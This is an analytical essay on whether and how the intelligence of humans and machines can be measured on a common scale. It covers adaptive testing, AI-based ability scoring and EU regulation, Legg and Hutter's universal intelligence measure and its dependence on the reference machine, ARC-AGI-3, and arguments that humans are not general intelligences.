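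A guess of 20 is best for a player who expects an average of 30, which falls within the range of about 22 to 33 that Kim gives for usual human guesses. So his models seem to have predicted people's guesses fairly accurately in this game, unlike the models in the other two studies. A model that ranks people below machines may overestimate them or estimate them about right, and only the overestimate would reveal it as a machine in Gans's test. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current ones still misjudge people's choices between gambles.

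### Frischmann's human-focused tests

Gans's judge treats irrationality as a sign of being human. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann has asked what it would mean if a person lacked that sign. In his "human-focused Turing tests", the tester picks a property that people associate with machines and checks whether any humans have it. *Reverse Turing Tests*, by the philosopher Danaher (2016), discusses four properties that Frischmann proposed.

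Two of them are mainly there to show that such tests are possible. In one, a person would count as machine-like if they kept up with a suitably slowed computer at fast, reliable arithmetic. The other involves producing random sequences. People trying this tend to avoid repeating themselves, although a fair coin tossed twenty times will give a run of at least four identical results about three times in four. Danaher doubts that either result would have much moral or philosophical significance. Someone who does well may just be good at sums or know something about randomness.

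Frischmann takes the third, common sense, more seriously. Machines had long lacked the unstated background beliefs that people use to get by, so a person without them would seem machine-like. He worries that technology can weaken this knowledge, and gives the example of a driver who follows a map application past obvious signs that they are going the wrong way. Language models now handle many everyday questions well, so such a driver resembles a simple machine rather than the most capable ones.

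The fourth property is rationality in the economist's sense of having consistent preferences and choosing whatever best satisfies them. A tester could give people and a machine the same choice problems and compare their answers. Danaher thinks this test is ethically important, because the biases that separate people from ideal maximisers are often part of what we find decent in them. He says that calling someone too machine-like in this respect may be a judgement of their character.

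Danaher also follows Frischmann in stressing that the surroundings of a test can make people seem more like machines. For example, an employer may enrol its staff in a pension scheme and raise their contributions over time unless they opt out. Many stay in out of laziness, because opting out takes effort. A tester who saw only their savings would take them for careful planners and score them as highly rational.

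## Computers that score human ability

Computers also score people's ability directly, in school exams, job applications and clinics. In most of these tests, people wrote the questions and the marking key, and the computer only administers the test. Some newer systems estimate ability from an essay or a few minutes of speech, without test questions. In both cases the score compares a person with other people, which limits what we can learn from it about people in general.

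### Adaptive tests

A paper test gives everyone the same questions, so able candidates spend time on easy questions and weaker candidates on ones they probably can't answer. In computerised adaptive testing, the program chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Effects of age and APOE ϵ4 genotype*, a study of blood pressure and thinking, used an adaptive test to measure older adults' vocabulary. They heard a word and touched whichever of four photographs on an iPad matched it best.

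These programs rely on item response theory, which models how a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on their ability. In the two-parameter version, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. Testers usually set the scale so that 0 is the average of a reference group and 1 is one standard deviation above it. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016) describes a version with a third parameter for lucky guesses, which matter in the iPad test because a blind guess has a one in four chance of being right.

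The test then runs as follows:

1. The program starts with an estimate of the person's ability, often the average of the reference group.
2. It calculates how informative each unused question would be at that ability, using the formula a²P(1 − P), and asks the most informative one.
3. It raises the estimate after a correct answer and lowers it after a wrong one.
4. It stops if the estimate is precise enough, or if it has reached a limit on time or questions. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

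*Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) applies this procedure to a 30-question physics test. The questions must come from a pool that testers have already calibrated, as *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) explains. To calibrate a question, testers give it to many people and estimate a and b from their answers.

Suppose the current estimate of a person's ability is θ = 1 and there are two unused questions, both with a = 1.5. If the first has difficulty 0, the person has about an 82 per cent chance of getting it right, and the question provides about 0.34 units of information. If the second has difficulty 1, the chance is 50 per cent and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56. The program picks the second, because the person would probably get the easier question right and a correct answer to it would reveal little.

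The physics study updates its estimate by treating ability as uncertain and averaging over the possible values. In a simple example, the only possible abilities are 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. People at these levels would answer the question of difficulty 1 correctly 18, 50 and 82 per cent of the time. A correct answer changes the probabilities of the three levels to about 9, 50 and 41 per cent, which raises the estimate from 1 to about 1.32. A wrong answer would lower it to 0.68.

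The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Ten questions that each provide 0.56 units of information give a standard error of about 0.42, or 6 points on an IQ scale. The program would need about 17 questions that each provide 0.34 units to match that. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* reports that adaptive tests can be as reliable and valid as fixed ones with up to 50 per cent fewer questions.

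The method also complicates the statistics. *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that each question depends on the earlier answers, so the answers are not independent even among people of the same ability, although the usual error calculation assumes they are. Early questions are a particular problem because the program chooses them using a poor estimate of the person's ability.

### Estimating ability from essays and speech

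An adaptive test still needs questions that people have written and calibrated. Researchers have recently tried to do without such questions by predicting test scores from ordinary language. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, for example, used essays written in 1969 by eleven-year-olds in a British study of children born in one week of 1958. The children had written about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. He added several hundred other measures, such as vocabulary and spelling errors, and trained a set of statistical programs to predict the children's test scores.

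Wolfram measured accuracy with R², calculated on children whose scores the programs had not seen:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. He made the same predictions from teachers' ratings and from genetic data:

| Ability at age 11 | Essay | Teacher | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
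| Reading | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Verbal | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Mathematical | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Non-verbal | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| General | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The result for general ability comes from 3,399 people and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 with the tests. This is impressive for one short essay, but the estimate for any one child could still be well off. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, the typical error would be about 10 points, and roughly a third of the children would be off by more. Wolfram's main results don't break the errors down by group, and he warns that children born in Britain in 1958 may not be like pupils today. Pupils today could also have a chatbot write the essay.

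Wolfram also cites an earlier and much larger study of 240,000 admission essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California. The essays explained up to 49 per cent of the variation in the applicants' scores on the SAT, a college entrance test. But the sample included only college applicants, so the result may not hold for other people.

Speech has been less informative. In *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, Heitz, Engler and Langer (2026) gave 1,003 British and American adults aged 60 or over standard cognitive tests and asked them to describe two drawings, which took about two and a half minutes in all. Using the recordings and demographic details such as age and education, their program predicted language scores with an R² of 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. R² was 0.13 for executive function, which covers planning and switching between tasks,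 0.05 for speed and 0.04 for memory.

Heitz and colleagues checked whether the program's errors differed by age, education, gender or country, and found no consistent bias. They don't list ethnicity among these checks, and about 91 per cent of the participants were white. All were native English speakers. The program relied partly on pauses, speaking rate and variety of vocabulary, which can also differ in people speaking a second language, so it could easily underrate them. It also gave considerable weight to a participant's country, because the British volunteers had scored higher than the Americans. Heitz and colleagues suspect that this difference reflects who signed up for the study. If so, the program would score British people slightly too high.

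An apparent success can also come from information that researchers thought they had removed. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict 66 measures of executive function from the voices of 231 healthy German adults. They had little or no success with 64 of them. The other two were completion times on a task of connecting items in order, with R² values of 0.26 and 0.21. But the predictions got worse when the researchers stopped correcting the voice data for age, sex and education, even though the program then had more information. They concluded that the correction had leaked this information into the data. The program may therefore have been partly estimating people's ages and schooling.

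Employers could use such estimates in recorded job interviews. *Better job application systems*, a 2025 article, presents a prototype that estimates general mental ability from these recordings, and recommends using behaviour that is hard to fake. But Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, found in mock interviews that what people said was useful, while tone of voice and visible behaviour added nothing. The evidence for the scores' validity was mixed, and some models did not separate ability well from other qualities. An employer trying to select for reasoning might unknowingly select for something else that makes people interview well.

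A language model can also write the test and mark it. In *The Feasibility of Large Language Models in Verbal Comprehension Assessment* (Hadar-Shoval, Lvovsky and colleagues, 2025), Claude wrote 30 questions for each of eight Israeli students, and Claude and GPT-4 marked the answers. Claude's scores correlated at 0.84 with the verbal part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, and GPT-4's at 0.77. With only eight students, Claude's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.97. One student scored 126 on the Wechsler test and about 111 with GPT-4. The researchers also corrected the models' addition errors, and told the models to change a mark when they gave full marks to an answer that a human marker had given zero, or the reverse. The correlations therefore overstate what the models would have achieved alone.

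Chatbot interviews seem to be an even weaker source of evidence. *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (2026) found that they gave some information about whether people felt their minds were declining, but that questionnaires and cognitive tasks were more informative. People's feelings about their memory are also different from their actual ability to remember things.

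The evidence is strongest for predicting school-related abilities from writing, but it comes mostly from one group of British children and from applicants to the University of California. The evidence for interviews and tests written by language models is too limited to support a decision about an individual.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many of these uses as high-risk. They include AI systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act permits high-risk systems but requires their developers to manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. People must also be told when such a system helps make decisions about them.

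Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to AI used in education and hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to a speech test sold for diagnosing dementia.

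Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An interview program that rated how nervous a candidate sounded would be illegal, while one that estimated reasoning ability from the candidate's words would be classed as high-risk. It's less clear whether the Act covers a traditional adaptive test, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people.

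### What an ability score means

Even a perfectly accurate and fair test would give only a relative score. In the two-parameter model, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between their ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b. If we added 100 to everyone's ability and to every question's difficulty, all the chances would stay the same. The answers don't determine where zero belongs on the scale, so testers have to choose a place for it, normally the average of some group.

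IQ tests score ability through norming. The publisher gives the test to a large, representative sample of the population, then converts the raw scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A score of 115 means someone did better than about 84 per cent of that population. If everyone improved by the same amount, new norms would put the average back at 100. Raw scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and publishers updated their norms in response.

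An IQ test can show that one person scores higher than another, but not that humans as a species are intelligent. The average would be 100 even if people were much less intelligent than they are. Like Turing's game, the test uses human performance as its standard without testing that standard, and only a scale that didn't come from people could avoid this.

The choice of sample matters even when we compare people with one another. Heitz and colleagues counted participants as low scorers if they fell more than 1.96 standard deviations below the norm for people like them. In a normally distributed population, about 2.5 per cent would score that low, but in their main sample between 7.8 and 17.2 per cent did, depending on the ability. They suggest that some participants may already have been in early decline. A mismatch between the participants and the norms could also have raised the share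 of low scorers.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues had no norms for the tests that Claude wrote, so they assumed that half marks meant an IQ of 100 and full marks an IQ of 150. But their instructions supplied a human standard by including examples of what would be easy, average or hard for a 30-year-old.

A machine could ignore human norms and write far harder questions. If a question had a difficulty of 6 on the scale in the earlier example, someone with an ability of 1 would have about one chance in 1,800 of answering it correctly, and its information at that ability would be about 0.001. Almost everyone would fail a test made of such questions, so it would reveal almost nothing about how people differ. It would show that people can't answer those questions, but someone would still have to argue that intelligence requires answering them.

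### Human tests given to machines

The same dependence on people makes it hard to interpret machines' scores on human tests. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that an intelligence test assumes the person taking it has human intelligence and measures how much. With a machine, we first need to know whether it has any. The questions also measure ability indirectly. A large vocabulary correlates with general ability in people, perhaps because able people pick up more words, but this doesn't hold if a child grew up with another language. It needn't hold for a machine either, since its developers chose its training text, which may even include the test.

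In *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, Klein and Kovacs (2024) gave an adaptive vocabulary test three times to each of two chatbots, which used the now outdated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both did better than about 95 per cent of people. Yet when a question came up more than once, the chatbots changed their answer 42 per cent of the time, and they sometimes gave answers that weren't among the options. Some inconsistency is expected, because an adaptive test picks questions that the test-taker has about an even chance of getting right. But a person who knows a word today usually still knows it tomorrow, and the published comparison with people doesn't show this difference in consistency.

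*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such studies, similarly warns that high scores may come from statistical shortcuts. It cites some models that reached top human levels on the verbal part of the Wechsler test and others that failed a short screening test for dementia. The review takes the failures as signs that the models lack deep understanding. This conclusion is too strong if the tests don't transfer from humans to models, because low scores are then as hard to interpret as high ones.

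The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose that the machines that multiply long numbers fastest also tend to be best at everything else. A machine examiner could then use multiplication as a quick and accurate test of other machines. People would score terribly on the same test, but the pattern among machines would not justify assuming that people who multiply poorly also reason poorly.

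## Universal intelligence tests taken by people and programs

A universal intelligence test would put people, animals and machines on one scale without using any of them as the norm. An IQ scale can't do that, because its average is based on the scores of a sample of people. On a universal scale, people as a species could score low. In 2014 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues gave the name "universal psychometrics" to the wider project of measuring mental abilities in any kind of system.

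### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known proposal is a formula that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, derived from the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts in. In each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent what earns rewards, so it has to find out, like a dog learning a trick for treats.

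One of their examples is a playground slide. An agent receives a small reward for each turn it rests at the bottom. It receives nothing for climbing, but if it slides down on the next turn, it receives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will therefore climb only by accident.

The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

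- π is the agent. Only its behaviour counts, so π can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.
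- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts 1,024 times less.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people are supposed to say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. This argument is slightly awkward because it relies on what human examiners mark as correct, while the measure should not depend on people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions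 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that remembers which actions have earned rewards scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

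Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human sense organs. They wondered whether people's scores might not be very high compared with those of some learning programs, but said this was difficult to know without experiments.

### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To know that a program is the shortest one that does a job, we would have to know what every shorter program does, and we can't always tell whether a program will ever stop running. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can keep improving its estimate but can't determine how close the estimate is.

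A common remedy is to replace K with a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps then has a complexity of 30, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Once we have found that program, we only need to check the limited number of shorter or faster programs that could have a complexity below 30, and we can stop each one after a fixed number of steps.

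Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in the 1990s for his C-test, which looks like part of an IQ test. One question asks for the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, and the question's complexity is 12. According to Legg and Hutter, the test gave plausible results when people took it, and they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. They objected that the C-test is passive, because people only spot patterns and nothing they do changes what happens next.

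In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed an interactive test that leaves out environments in which the agent's actions stop mattering. Legg and Hutter's formula includes these, even ones that give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The test's rewards range from −1 to 1 and are balanced so that random behaviour scores 0 on average. The test begins with very simple environments and moves to more complex ones while the agent does well, much as an adaptive test does with questions. The examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate, though a longer test gives a better one.

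An intelligence test needs many environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single environment can measure intelligence, at least when neither the agent nor the environment involves chance. For any agent, a second agent could ignore everything it observes, repeat a recorded list of the first agent's actions, and earn exactly the same reward. The list is a much smaller version of Block's table of replies that works for only one environment.

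### Twenty people against Q-learning

In 2011 a research group at Valencia gave a prototype of the interactive test to people and to a program. Insa Cabrera (2011) describes the experiment in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised.

In each exercise, the player and two characters called Good and Evil move around a small network of cells. Good drops a reward in its cell and Evil drops a penalty, and both last for only one turn, so the player scores well by predicting where Good will go next. Good and Evil each repeat the same sequence of moves, such as 203210200, where each digit stands for an available move. The player's score is the average reward per turn.

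The program was Q-learning, a standard method from the 1980s. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation and adjusts the estimates after each reward. Insa Cabrera first ran it alone for 10,000 turns in an environment with eight cells, where it scored about 0.63. A simple rule that steps onto Good whenever Good is within reach scored about 0.5, and a program that could see Good's and Evil's next moves scored 0.83. Over hundreds of other environments, Q-learning did worse as complexity rose, which is the result one would hope for from such a test.

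Twenty doctoral students, researchers and professors from a university department, aged 20 to 50, each took one test of seven exercises, with three cells in the first exercise and nine in the last. The exercises lasted from 20 to 80 turns each and 350 turns in all, or a little over twenty minutes at four seconds a turn. Q-learning, the program they were compared with, played the same exercises separately.

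The instructions told people which symbol represented them, that there were rewards to collect and that speed didn't count, but didn't mention Good and Evil. These appeared on the screen as neutral shapes, because a skull for Evil would have given people a hint that the program couldn't use.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
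| Correlation between score and complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The program, Q-learning, scored slightly higher than people, but the difference was well within chance. The result doesn't show that the two were equal either, because Insa Cabrera's statistics are compatible with a true lead of about 0.05 for people or about 0.09 for Q-learning.

He took it for granted that people are much more intelligent than Q-learning, so he concluded that the test had failed to place them on a common scale. He mainly suspected the weighting, because a test that gives most of the weight to simple environments will rarely require the things people are good at, such as reusing what they learned in an earlier problem or dealing with other people. He also admitted that the sample was small and that he had greatly simplified the original design.

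The weighting can't be the whole explanation, because the prototype hardly used it. Insa Cabrera chose the number of cells in each exercise by hand and gave every exercise the same importance. Other features of the experiment may have mattered more. Most participants said that they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and that the coloured cells had distracted them. Q-learning received an exact list of who was in which cell. Insa Cabrera had also tuned it by trying 400 combinations of settings in 1,000 sessions each, while the people got no practice.

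Insa Cabrera distrusted the test because its result looked wrong, but it looked wrong only by the human standard, which the test was supposed to do without. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) offers a way to defend him. Chen borrows from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap the idea that a scientific definition should fit most of the cases in which people already use a word. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact, but nobody would accept it. Carnap allowed for exceptions, as when zoologists decided that whales are not fish, so a universal test might likewise correct our opinion of some animal or machine. It would need much more than seven short exercises to correct our opinion of people and Q-learning, so Insa Cabrera was probably right to doubt the test first. But this means the test has not replaced the human standard, which is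 still the check on whether it works.

### The choice of reference machine

A deeper problem with the weights is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language we write it in, or more precisely on the imaginary computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. An environment about multiplying is simple in a language with a built-in command for long multiplication, but it may be quite complex in a language built for describing moving shapes.

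For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose machine can run a translator for any other, so changing machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the task is only to predict a sequence, the change causes a limited number of extra mistakes. But a translator 100 bits long could multiply or divide an environment's weight by as much as 2¹⁰⁰.

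In an invented example with two environments, a person earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and a program earns 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities of 1 and 4, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/16. On another machine, the complexities are swapped, and so are the weights.

| | Weights 1/2 and 1/16 | Weights 1/16 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46 | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 |
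| Program | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 |

The winner has changed even though neither the person nor the program has done anything differently. Each leads by 0.6 in its better environment, so the person wins whenever the first environment has the greater weight, and an examiner who is free to set the weights can decide which of them wins.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the real measure has this weakness in an extreme form. Changing the reference machine can move the score of any behaviour that a program could produce arbitrarily close to the maximum. It can also move the score of the original AIXI, the best possible agent on the old machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective", although Hutter had invented AIXI and helped to invent the measure.

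The main step in their argument is to construct a world that punishes disobedience:

1. Pick any way of behaving that a program could produce, however foolish.
2. Describe a world that looks completely ordinary as long as the agent behaves in that way. The first time it does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 on every later turn.
3. Choose the weights so that this world counts for far more than all the others together.

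Suppose that the punishing world has a weight of 0.5, all ordinary worlds together have a weight of 0.005, and the foolish behaviour earns an average of 0.2 in ordinary worlds. The punishing world looks exactly like the ordinary ones until the agent disobeys, so an obedient agent scores 0.505 × 0.2, or about 0.1, and never finds evidence that it could safely stop obeying. An agent that disobeys on its first turn gets nothing from the punishing world and at most 0.005 from the rest. Leike and Hutter call a set of weights like this a "dogmatic prior" because the threat of punishment makes AIXI follow an arbitrary doctrine.

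They also describe a machine on which every agent gets the same score if only a fixed number of turns count. The machine scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that they make no difference to its average score over all environments.

This means that a person can get almost any score, depending on the choice of reference machine. If some program could reproduce everything a particular woman would do, there is a reference machine on which her score is close to the maximum possible. An examiner could also build one that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where every reward after her usual first move is 0, and her score would then be close to 0.

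Leike and Hutter show that, across the full set of computable environments, no agent can match another in every environment and beat it in some. Whatever an agent does, some environment rewards only that behavior. A superintelligence therefore cannot be assumed to outscore a person under every choice of weights. It could outdo people in every environment that anybody cares about, but someone would then have to specify those environments.

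### Attempts to rescue the measure

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected the remaining differences to be minor for highly intelligent agents. This is a reasonable answer to the most contrived cases. For example, the machine that makes all agents tie has no short programs, and would be useful only for proving a theorem. Legg and Hutter also found that sensible choices of machine had little effect on the ranking of their own simple examples.

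But calling one machine simpler than another requires a standard of simplicity, which the reference machine was supposed to provide. One could require any acceptable machine to have a short translator to and from some agreed machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that this just moves the problem to choosing the agreed machine. People would probably agree on languages that seem natural to them. A machine examiner might find other languages natural, and in a close contest like the one between the person and the program, even a modest difference in the weights could decide the result.

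Alexander proposes replacing the weights with an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earned more in it, or for a tie. In the two-environment example, the person and the program get one vote each, so the method needs a rule for combining votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters and at least three options, a rule can satisfy two modest conditions only if one voter dictates every result. The first condition is that if every voter prefers one option to another, the group must too. The second is that the group's choice between two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two.

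A fair rule is possible when the voters are infinitely many environments. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. If a set loses, the environments outside it win, and adding environments to a winning set never makes it lose. In some ultrafilters no single environment is a dictator, but mathematicians can prove only that these exist and can't give an explicit example. Alexander presents the method as a way to prove general facts about comparing agents, and it does this well. However, an examiner would still have to choose an ultrafilter, and different ultrafilters can give different winners.

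A more modest approach would be to score people and programs using several reasonable reference machines and trust only the comparisons that come out the same on all of them. This gives up the idea of a single true score. It might still show that people are more intelligent than a coin-tossing program, and we could see which results depend on the choice of reference machine.

### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3

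The AI researcher François Chollet takes nearly the opposite approach and openly builds the comparison with people into the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. By this definition, if two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent.

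High skill alone therefore proves little about intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough training data. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, disagrees and counts a language model as intelligent in a domain if it reliably solves that kind of problem, even if its developers have frozen it so that it can't learn anything more. Ng treats efficient learning as a separate quality. Chollet's view seems more useful for understanding the 2011 experiment, where the final scores were nearly equal but didn't show the program's 400,000 tuning sessions or the people's lifetime of other experience.

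Chollet wants tests to state what knowledge they assume, so that comparisons are fair. He proposes a short list based on research with infants: knowledge that objects hold together and persist, knowledge that some things pursue goals, and elementary counting and geometry. He accepts that these are human starting points, partly because he denies that humans are general intelligences. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, claimed that their measure was "in no way anthropocentric".

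The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. A system's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people, which reflects Chollet's interest in efficiency.

Machines began very badly. The leading models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out, though newer ones have done far better.

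A machine's score also depends on its harness, the software that shows the model the game, records earlier turns and carries out the model's moves. The same model may do much better with a harness that keeps better records.

Such a difference makes it unclear whether the test-taker is the model alone or the model with its harness. If the harness did part of the work, the model arguably deserves less credit for a higher score, but people also play better with a notebook, and we don't usually consider them less intelligent for using one. The 2011 participants might have scored higher with plainer cells, just as a model may score higher with better record-keeping. To compare people and machines fairly, testers would have to specify what help each may use, and there is no obviously neutral way to decide.

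ARC-AGI-3 can show that a machine learns less efficiently than people, but people as a group could not fail it, because its designers wanted games that people can solve. Walsh's rules for machine-written questions similarly require people to do well. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but any one person may not be able to solve them all, so an individual could still do poorly.

A machine could write the same kind of test using its own starting knowledge, which might include facts about radio waves that French's imaginary machines would learn early in life. People would start without that knowledge, so they would get extra credit under Chollet's definition for whatever they managed to learn, whereas a plain count of games solved would show only how far behind they were.

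## Could a superintelligent examiner find that humans are not intelligent?

People would probably do badly on a test that a superintelligence wrote for its own kind, but a low score alone wouldn't show that they lack intelligence. The examiner would also need a standard that people fail and a good reason to call that standard "intelligence". The literature contains many possible standards but little justification for defining intelligence by them.

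### An essay by GPT-3

In 2020 Arram Sabeti, an early user of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published an essay by the model called *Human Intelligence?* He had watched many people debate whether computers can be intelligent and thought it only fair to ask an AI about humans. The essay lists human mistakes, including the flat Earth, alchemy and bloodletting, and includes the question of why humans "keep being wrong about everything" if they are so smart. It describes the brain as "the worst computer in the known universe", on the grounds that computers calculate faster and store more. It ends with advice to AIs to pass the Turing test by insulting people.

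This is a good parody of how people talk about machines. Critics of AI also list a program's silly errors, describe its workings in unflattering terms and conclude that it can't really think. But the essay isn't evidence that GPT-3 believed any of it. Sabeti's prompt described a dryly humorous essay by an AI on how doubtful it is that humans think with their "messy biological processes", and he picked the best responses. If he had asked for an essay in praise of the human mind, GPT-3 would presumably have written that instead.

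The essay does not quite conclude that humans are unintelligent, either. It considers whether intelligence is the ability to form correct hypotheses or to make correct decisions, and finds humans bad at both. A hostile examiner would fail them on that basis. GPT-3's text drops both definitions and settles on "intelligence is whatever humans do", a standard no human could fail. This is a joke, but Insa Cabrera did something similar in earnest. When a simple program performed about as well as his human participants, he concluded that the test was at fault.

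### Yampolskiy's case that humans are not general

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a serious case against part of the human standard. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), he imagines a company that invites you to try its new AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that its AI is human-level, and most people can't do those things either. Yampolskiy's point is that "human-level" doesn't mean "general", because humans are not general intelligences. He argues as follows:

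1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. Machines can learn some tasks that no human can learn.
3. Therefore humans are not general.

The conclusion follows, but both premises are open to doubt.

A single exception is enough to fail this definition. Yampolskiy says that humans can't learn animal "languages", so dolphins alone might be enough to show that we aren't general, even without a machine. The examiner also isn't general if people can learn even one thing that it can't. Yampolskiy expects a true general intelligence to have no such gaps, because it would combine the abilities of all specialised programs.

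Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree that humans aren't general, but they think no finite system could be. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. A method can therefore gain on some problems only by losing on others. Yampolskiy answers that an AI could escape the theorem by keeping many methods and choosing a suitable one each time. But choosing a method and then applying it is itself a method, so the theorem still applies. The theorem may not matter much here, though, because it counts all possible problems equally, and nearly all of them have no learnable pattern. It would allow a superintelligence to beat people at every problem that has a pattern, as long as it did slightly worse on the rest.

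To support his second premise, Yampolskiy lists tasks that programs had already done, such as estimating a face from a recording of speech, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a retinal image whether someone smokes. He says that people without computers can't do such things "to any degree". That is too strong, since anyone who can tell a child's voice from an old man's knows something about the speaker's face. He also doesn't cite any attempt to train people in these tasks.

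He does suggest that we could prove a task is beyond us by estimating how fast an average person learns it and showing that even 120 years would be too short. Somebody who studied one example a second without sleeping would get through about 3.8 billion in that time, so no human could acquire a skill that required ten billion. But the ten billion has to be the number a person needs, and people often need far fewer examples than a program does. Even a task that met this condition would show only that human lives are too short, because a longer-lived person with the same brain could learn it.

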